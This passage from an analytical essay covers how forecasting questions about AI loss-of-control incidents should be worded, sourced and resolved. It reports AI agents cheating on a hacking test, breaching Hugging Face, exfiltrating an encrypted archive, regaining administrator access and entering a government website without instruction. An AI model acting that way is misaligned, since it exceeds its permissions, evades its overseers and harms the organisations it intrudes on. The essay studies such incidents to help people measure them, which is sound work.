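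The market's history provides a rough check. By the first trader's count, two and a half years had passed without a documented theft of weights from a major lab. A version of Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that hasn't happened yet by dividing the time left by the total time. With 0.65 years left, that gives 0.65/(2.5 + 0.65), or 21%. The rule assumes almost nothing about how often labs announce such thefts, so 21% is a high estimate for YES.

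These estimates suggest that 41% was too high. The price is weak evidence to the contrary, because the second trader moved it from 43.3% to 39.6% with a bet of only 78 units of play money.

The criteria also exclude some events that a policymaker might worry about just as much. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, so it can copy some of the model's abilities without stealing its weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) reports that attackers who breached Fireworks AI, which hosts other firms' models, in some cases reached partly built models. Fireworks isn't one of the four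 labs, so even a confirmed theft there wouldn't count.

### Did the Hugging Face swarm take OpenAI's weights?

Metaculus question 45467, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July*, concerns something that had either happened or not before anyone made a forecast. On September 9, 2026, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%.

Suppose a theft is never falsely confirmed. If the public would learn of nine in ten such thefts by the deadline, a 7% forecast implies an 8% chance that weights left OpenAI. If it would learn of half, the chance is 14%, and if it would learn of a fifth, 35%. So a forecaster who trusts OpenAI to disclose a theft and one who doesn't could both enter 7% while disagreeing widely about what happened in July.

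The evidence about July mostly suggests that the agents didn't steal their own weights. They were trying to cheat on a hacking test, and a copy of their weights wouldn't have helped. OpenAI describes one agent that split a 16-megabyte archive into five encrypted parts and uploaded them to a public site, which shows that agents could move data out. But a large model's weights usually take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so copying them would have been much harder to hide.

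On the other hand, some agents gained extensive access inside OpenAI. On July 19, agents running on another internal model regained administrator access to a service in the research systems and obtained tokens connected to the service that stores the company's cloud secrets. By July 23, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the family of internal models involved in the incident. It later moved copies to restricted storage and began replacing the encryption keys. A careful company would take these steps whether or not anyone had copied the weights, and they wouldn't recover a copy that someone had already taken.

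The July 19 activity also creates a problem with the question's wording, because OpenAI treats it as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. If weights had left that day, forecasters holding YES would say that the same swarm had taken them, and those holding NO would quote OpenAI's report. The outside investigators couldn't settle the matter because the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was beyond the scope of their work, so confirmation would probably have to come from OpenAI.

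The forecast should also fall as the deadline approaches without a confirmation, even if opinions about what happened in July hardly change. Suppose that in September a forecaster saw a 14% chance that weights left, expected half of such thefts to be publicly confirmed by December 31, and expected half of those confirmations to come by November 1. If nobody had confirmed a theft by November 1, her forecast should be 3.6%, down from 7% in September. Her probability that weights left should fall only to about 11%.

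### People who already know the answer

Few people can know that a theft has happened, but many employees may know that their company is about to announce one, and they could profit by betting on it. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over activity on prediction markets, including Polymarket. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the report, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that the person had used confidential company information. OpenAI hasn't described the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether any concerned a safety incident.

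There may have been others. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades around OpenAI-related events since March 2023. It considered factors such as account age, trading history and bet size. These patterns justify suspicion but don't prove that any of the traders worked for OpenAI.

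If a market asked whether a company would disclose an escape, an insider who knew that the announcement was coming next Tuesday could buy YES at 10 cents and receive a dollar. An insider who knew that an agent had escaped but the company had decided to say nothing would buy NO, pushing the YES price down. That second trade would make the price a better forecast of the announcement, but because the price would fall after an escape, it would be a worse guide to the danger.

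US law covers at least some of these trades. According to National Law Review, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, has to show that a trader misused information in breach of a duty to its source. An AI company's employee would probably be in much the same position as a Google engineer who allegedly made more than $1 million by betting on the company's list of most-searched people before it was published. The engineer's defence has argued that the trading took place outside the United States. Other defendants might argue that a contract on an event with no economic consequence isn't a "swap" and so falls outside the CFTC's powers. That argument would be harder to make about stolen model weights than about a list of popular searches.

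A company that bet on its own announcement would be harder to prosecute for insider trading, because the information would be its own. George Santos, a former congressman, allegedly traded on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. The CFTC charged him with manipulation, alleging that he had made misleading statements about his plans, and the case has settled. Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) adds that trying to influence the event behind a contract can also bring liability.

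The law firm Katten's article *Trading On Integrity* (2026) calls this problem "outcome agency" and describes it as a greater risk than distorted prices. Some exchanges now bar anyone who can influence an outcome from trading on it, whether or not they have breached a duty. Such a rule should cover an AI company's executives in a market on what the company will disclose.

Tarek Mansour, who runs the prediction market Kalshi, argues that open trading makes cheats easier to catch. According to The Block, he said at DC Fintech Week in October that about 100 people had complained within minutes of Santos's trades. But everyone knew whose attendance that market was about. Hundreds of employees might know about an incident at an AI lab, and a Polymarket wallet doesn't show its owner's name.

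A company can still settle a question without placing a bet. A lab that discovered a theft on December 10 could wait until January 5 to disclose it for ordinary legal reasons, and every question about the theft with a December 31 deadline would resolve NO. Some criteria also give weight to a company's denial. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* is openly about disclosure and accepts attribution by a government, but an explicit denial by the victim "weighs heavily against Yes resolution". A company embarrassed by a theft would have a reason to deny it.

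### Asking both questions

A question writer can ask about disclosure and the event separately. For Calder, the invented company whose agent rented outside servers, the first question would ask whether the company will acknowledge such an event by January 1, 2028. The second would ask whether the event happened by that date, but the resolver would wait until January 1, 2033, and use all evidence available by then.

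If the first forecast is 8% and the second is 20%, forecasters expect the company to acknowledge about 40% of the events that will be known by 2033. This ratio helps explain why the first forecast has moved.

| Situation | Disclosure by the deadline | Event, judged five years later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8% | 20% | 0.40 |
| The company becomes more secretive | 4% | 20% | 0.20 |
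| Its agents become safer | 4% | 10% | 0.40 |
| A law makes it publish incidents | 16% | 20% | 0.80 |

A forecaster who saw only the disclosure question couldn't tell the second row from the third. Asking both questions also lets us check the forecasts for consistency. Unless forecasters expect a false acknowledgment, the first forecast shouldn't be higher than the second, because an event that becomes public by 2028 will still be public in 2033.

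The 2023 breach of OpenAI shows why it helps to judge a question well after the period it covers. The attackers reached an internal forum, and the public learned of it only in 2024. A question about whether OpenAI would disclose a breach in 2023 would have resolved NO, but one about whether a breach happened that year, judged two years later, could have resolved YES.

However, the second question is still about disclosure, with a later deadline. If only half of all events ever became public, a 20% forecast on that question would imply a 40% chance that the event happened, and the company would be acknowledging 20% of events by the first deadline, not 40%. Secrecy would also lower the second forecast somewhat, so the table's second row is oversimplified. The pair of questions is a good measure of the difference between early and late disclosure, but it misses events that are never disclosed.

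Thin markets also make the ratio unreliable. One bet moved the price in the stolen-weights market by almost four percentage points. If forecasts of 8% and 20% could each be wrong by four points, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.75. Few people may want to forecast a question that won't produce a score for five years, and in a real-money market, their stakes could be tied up for most of that time. Judging the event after two years would be a reasonable compromise, though it would miss more of the incidents that companies hide.

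For the Hugging Face swarm, the second question could ask whether any of OpenAI's weights left the company, with an answer due at the end of 2028 from someone who had examined the logs. That person might be able to establish that no weights left, which couldn't be established from a lack of announcements by December 2026. OpenAI would have to keep the logs until the end of 2028 and agree to let that person read them.

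## How should a question combine sources and settle conflicts?

A question can accept evidence from several sources, which helps when one of them reports nothing. But the sources may contradict each other, so the resolver needs a rule for choosing between them. Much of the experience with such conflicts comes from Polymarket, where large sums depend on the answers. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket's prices, describes the process. Someone proposes an outcome after the event or the deadline, and others have a short time to dispute it. If the dispute persists, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer.

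### Four disputed contracts

One contract would pay out if Nicolás Maduro won Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a forum post, quotes the contract's rule, which made official information from Venezuela the primary source but added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". The government declared Maduro the winner, while the opposition published figures showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, won. The market resolved to González on August 6, with $6.15 million bet. CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language news site, reports that Polymarket had at first shown Maduro as the winner.

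Polymarket's rule didn't specify which source would prevail if its sources disagreed. The post's author would probably have resolved to Maduro because of the word "primary", but doubted that anyone seriously believed he had won legitimately. So Polymarket's answer was probably true but hard to get from the rule. Manifold avoided the conflict by asking whom the electoral council would declare the winner, so the answer could only be Maduro. Metaculus accepted the council's results "or other credible sources" and also resolved to Maduro.

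A contract on the end of the US government shutdown in November 2025 relied on one source, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. It would resolve to the first day on which OPM announced that the government was no longer shut down. A related contract, whose text the data site Struct reproduces, counted the announcement date even if OPM gave a later date for reopening.

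President Trump signed the funding bill late on November 12, but OPM didn't update its website until November 13. *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama* (Squiffs and Capozzalo, 2025) reports that the price of a November 12 ending peaked at 97% before he signed, then fell to 72% by 11 p.m. and 1% at midnight. The market followed its rule, so its price was a forecast of when OPM would update its website rather than when the shutdown would end. A question tied to an AI company's incident page would have the same weakness, and the delay could be months.

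A third contract asked whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. On June 24, he wore a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt to a NATO summit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first resolved to YES and then, after more disputes, to NO, with $242 million traded. The rule required "a consensus of credible reporting", and the BBC and Reuters had called the outfit a suit, according to an earlier article in The Defiant. Even so, NO won 93.25% of the last vote, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. UMA voters had decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. A menswear expert told Wired that the June outfit met the technical definition, but most people wouldn't think of it as one.

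Everyone had seen the photographs, so a better source wouldn't have helped. The question writer needed to define "suit", and "loss of control" needs a definition even more.

The fourth contract, on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files in 2025, resolved YES on December 10 after $16 million of trading. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* found no declassification order and no consensus of credible reporting. It found only that a Pentagon office had added some images to its public collection, as it routinely does. According to a report reposted on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the proposer argued that the office is part of the Defense Department, which answers to Trump, and had described "newly declassified videos".

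This looks like a false positive, although that depends on who counts as the administration and whether the videos were really new. Accrue's *Trump declassifies new UFO files by...?* reproduces a contract with a March 2026 deadline. The contract expressly includes the Defense Department and its components in the administration, which settles the first question.

### Who votes on the disputes

In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of a year of UMA votes that linked at least 60% of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes. Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. The foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

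These figures show a conflict of interest but not how often it changed a result, since the voter with a stake may have held very few tokens. UMA's fines for voting with the minority may matter more, because they give voters a reason to guess how others will vote. In the suit dispute, the safest vote was to repeat the decision from May, whether or not it was right.

One voter, who admitted betting on disputes he helped to decide, told the Journal that people with no stake spend "five minutes max" on research. He was defending his own conduct, but effort matters when the evidence may be on page 15 of a technical report, as it was for ROME. A better solution is to pay people for their time and bar them from betting.

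Polymarket has been building a system that can draw on UMA, Chainlink (a service that supplies outside data to blockchains) and other sources, and planned to use it for new contracts from November 2, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). A data feed can settle a bet on the price of bitcoin, but no such feed exists for what an AI agent did on a private server.

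### Any of the sources, or all of them?

A question that accepts either a developer's acknowledgment or credible reporting will miss fewer events than one that requires both, but it will more often count events that didn't happen, because an error in either source is enough.

In the earlier illustration, the developer's acknowledgment had a sensitivity of 0.50 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, and the press had 0.80 and 0.08. If their errors are independent, an "either" rule misses an event only when both sources miss it, so s = 1 − 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.90. It avoids a false alarm only when neither source raises one, so f = 1 − 0.99 × 0.92 ≈ 0.089. Under a "both" rule, s = 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 and f = 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008.

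| Rule | s | f | Wrong answers in 1,000 questions if p = 0.30 | Wrong answers in 1,000 questions if p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 0.50 | 0.01 | 157 | 20 |
| Press only | 0.80 | 0.08 | 116 | 82 |
| Either | 0.90 | 0.089 | 92 | 89 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.0008 | 181 | 13 |

The "either" rule produces the fewest mistakes about fairly common events and the most about rare ones, and the reverse is true of the "both" rule.

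But the errors aren't independent, because much of the press coverage repeats what the company has announced. If the press reported every company statement, true or false, an "either" rule would be no better than the press alone, and a "both" rule would be no better than the developer alone. The false-positive rate for "both" would rise from 0.0008 to 0.01, and its wrong answers about rare events would rise from 13 to 20, the same number a resolver would get wrong by always entering NO.

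The sources also miss some of the same incidents. If an agent never leaves its developer's network, the company may not notice and reporters will have nothing to find. A newspaper story can also push a company into confirming an incident, as the Journal's did with Google. These effects make a "both" rule more sensitive than the 0.40 in the table.

Adding sources also helps little if they all depend on the same figures. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* describes a contract on whether Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts. It relied on a website that tracked the cuts. The site showed more than $3 billion, but Protos says this total was based on false claims by the department. *When prediction markets fail*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z crypto, recommends diverse, redundant sources. It cites a contract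 about territory in Ukraine that relied on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result.

The sources a question accepts for each fact should depend on who could know it. The victim of a break-in can show that somebody got in, but usually can't show who gave the order. Hugging Face's first notice, for example, was right about the intrusion but wrong to suggest a human attacker. The developer can use its logs to show whether anyone told the agent to break in. So a question can accept many sources for the break-in but only a few for the lack of an instruction, which should reduce errors from sources guessing about facts they couldn't know.

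### Event date or report date?

In June 2026, Polymarket traders disputed the outcome of a bet on whether Strategy, a US company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. According to The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31 but disclosed the sale only on June 1, in a securities filing.

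Polymarket then added a note to the market's page: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* puts the trading volume at more than $60 million and reports that voters could choose NO based on the announcement, YES based on the sale, or "Too Early". The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that NO won.

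Judged by the event, this was a false negative caused by a one-day delay in disclosure. One trader complained that Polymarket's note had changed the rules, and The Block quotes another as saying that the market should have depended on the transaction, not its disclosure. AI incidents take far longer to be disclosed, so a question writer who doesn't specify whether the event or its disclosure counts is likely to face the same argument. Either choice can make sense, but the writer has to make it before forecasting starts.

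*Whether Is Not When* shows why it helps to record several dates. Its data set dates each event by the first web report that met the contract's rule, because the time of resolution depends on proposals and votes. A question about loss of control should use the event's date to decide whether the event falls within the question's window, and the report's date only to decide whether the evidence arrived in time.

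The evidence can then have a later deadline than the event. In the earlier model of disclosure lags, 180 extra days raised the average sensitivity for a 90-day question from 0.17 to 0.44. One extra day would have been enough for Strategy's sale. Forecasting should stop when the event window closes, because anyone who forecasts after that is only guessing what will come out. According to The Block, one trader claimed on X that he had lost $500,000 on the Strategy contract after placing a bet on June 1, when the market was still open.

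### Denials, retractions and labels

The criteria should give a company's denial weight only when it contradicts a fact that the question requires. If Amazon had said that Kiro never deleted the environment, the resolver would have had to weigh that against the newspaper's four sources. Amazon instead blamed user error, which doesn't dispute the deletion, so a question about what Kiro did can ignore it.

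Sources also correct themselves. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes a contract on whether a very large earthquake would happen before August. Somebody proposed an outcome soon after the US Geological Survey, the named source, reported a qualifying earthquake, but the agency routinely revises such readings, sometimes within hours. Anthropic corrected its claim about request rates after a day, and the story of the drone that killed its operator lasted only a day or two. If the resolver had to wait two weeks before entering YES, all of these corrections would arrive in time. A later retraction could still reverse the answer until the evidence deadline.

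Even when a question defines its key terms, people may still dispute the facts. Adams (2026), in *It's Not On The House*, describes two contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket resolved its contract to YES. Under Kalshi's rules, dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument didn't count, but Kalshi couldn't tell whether she had sung. It settled at the last traded price, paying 74 cents for each NO contract and 26 cents for each YES. Adams, a lawyer, advises platforms to define key terms, specify which evidence controls and disclose in advance how they will handle ambiguities.

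AI questions often use words like "deployed", which have the same problem. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports a dispute over whether Polymarket's own US platform was "live" when only a small group of testers could use it. Question writers can include internal models by leaving out the word "deployed", or exclude them by requiring that paying customers had access.

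### Private confirmation, panels and annulment

Some criteria, like those of the sandbagging question, accept private confirmation that forecasters can't check. A compromise is to count it only if the resolver can publish who confirmed the event and what they confirmed. That would exclude some real events, but nobody would lose a bet because of evidence they couldn't see.

Some questions need judgement whatever the source, and a named panel can provide it. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls such a panel a "resolution council". The list is on the website of the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere. The council could subjectively resolve questions that otherwise have no source. Many of the questions are about its best estimate of a quantity, such as the computing power used in the largest training run, or the Chinese government's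 spending on training AI models, which China probably won't publish.

The list also shows the limits of this approach. One question is about the chance that the first model trained with a given multiple of GPT-4's computing power will send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. The list marks this as possibly unresolvable. According to a note on a question about extinction risk, the council "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters". A panel that can't see a company's logs would have the same problem judging whether a secret escape had happened.

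A panel could resolve a question with a probability instead of YES or NO. Under the Brier score, a forecaster's best report is the average probability she expects the panel to enter. In the earlier example of 100 companies, events happen at 20 and the press reports eight of them. Suppose the panel enters 100% for those eight and 12/92, or about 13%, for each of the others. The average is 20%, which equals the chance of an event.

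That works only if the panel knows how many events stay secret. A panel that thought the press caught 80% of events, when it caught 40%, would infer ten events from the eight reports. It would enter about 2% for each case without a report, and the best forecast would fall to 10%. Forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinion about secrecy. For questions on loss of control, using the panel only to settle disputes about public evidence is safer.

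The members should have no stake in the outcome, and the question should name them before it opens. a16z crypto suggests that a language model could do this job, with the model and its instructions fixed in advance. This would prevent anyone from changing the rules midway, but a model wouldn't have access to private logs either.

Annulment should be rare, because it would probably remove more potential YES answers than NO answers. It also hurts people who have traded across several related markets, as the post on Venezuela points out. But ambiguity may be much more common in AI questions than Polymarket's 0.2% suggests. One commenter on that post guessed that a third of AI questions on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to move their forecast by more than ten points. That guess includes any ambiguous wording, whether or not it led to a dispute.

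### A model question

The question below puts these choices together.

**Between January 1 and December 31, 2027, will an AI system built by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI enter another organisation's computer system without permission and without anyone telling it to?**

1. **Entry.** The AI system read non-public data, ran commands or changed files on a computer that another organisation owned or rented, and that organisation hadn't allowed it. It doesn't matter who was running the AI system.
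2. **No instruction.** Nobody told the system to enter that computer, including an outsider who planted text for it to read. An order to attack a test target isn't an order to attack anyone else.
3. **Date.** The entry happened in 2027. If the evidence gives only a range of dates, the whole range must fall within 2027.
4. **Evidence of entry.** A public statement by the developer or the victim, a published finding by a public body, or an outlet's own reporting can establish the entry. An allegation in a lawsuit can't.
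5. **Evidence that nobody gave the order.** This must come from the developer's public statement, a public body's published finding, a named investigator who has seen the logs, or logs that an outlet has published.
6. **Deadline.** All the evidence must be public by June 28, 2028. Forecasting closes on December 31, 2027.
7. **Waiting period.** The resolver enters YES 14 days after the evidence is complete, unless a source has withdrawn a necessary part of it. If a source does so later, the resolver corrects the answer until the evidence deadline.
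8. **Conflicts.** If sources disagree about a required fact, a panel of three decides which account is more likely to be true, and publishes its reasons. The question names the members before it opens, and they can't bet on it or work for the five companies. What anyone calls the event has no effect.
9. **Private statements.** These count only if the panel can publish who made them and what they confirmed.
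10. **Otherwise NO.** If qualifying evidence hasn't appeared by the deadline, the answer is NO. The platform annuls the question only if fewer than two panel members can serve.

Suppose the same question had covered 2026, with evidence allowed until June 29, 2027, and each incident were considered on its own. Hugging Face's notice of July 16 would establish the entry, but not whose system it was or whether someone had ordered the attack. OpenAI's announcement of July 21 would identify the models as its own, but the panel might disagree about whether it also established that no one had ordered the attack. If the panel accepted the announcement, the resolver would enter YES on August 4. If it didn't, the accounts of August 26 by OpenAI and the outside investigators would settle the point, and the resolver would enter YES on September 9. Under clause 2, it wouldn't matter that people had told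 the agents to hack test targets. The dispute about Modal Labs wouldn't matter either, because a computer that a customer rents counts as the customer's own under the question's terms.

The Medicare case is harder. Press reports by mid-November 2026 could establish that OpenAI's agent had got into the website in June, if the outlets had done their own reporting. The company's private notice to the Australian government wouldn't count, and neither would the allegations in California's complaint. OpenAI's general remark that it had notified affected organisations wouldn't show that the agent had got in without being told to.

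OpenAI's incident page might supply the missing evidence. By mid-October it had listed a June case in which a model got round a government website's access controls. If the resolver could match that entry to the Australian site, and the entry made clear that nobody had ordered the access, the question would resolve to YES. Otherwise it would stay open until June 29, 2027, and then resolve to NO unless new evidence had appeared. A rule that accepted press reports for both facts would have resolved the question to YES in November, probably correctly.
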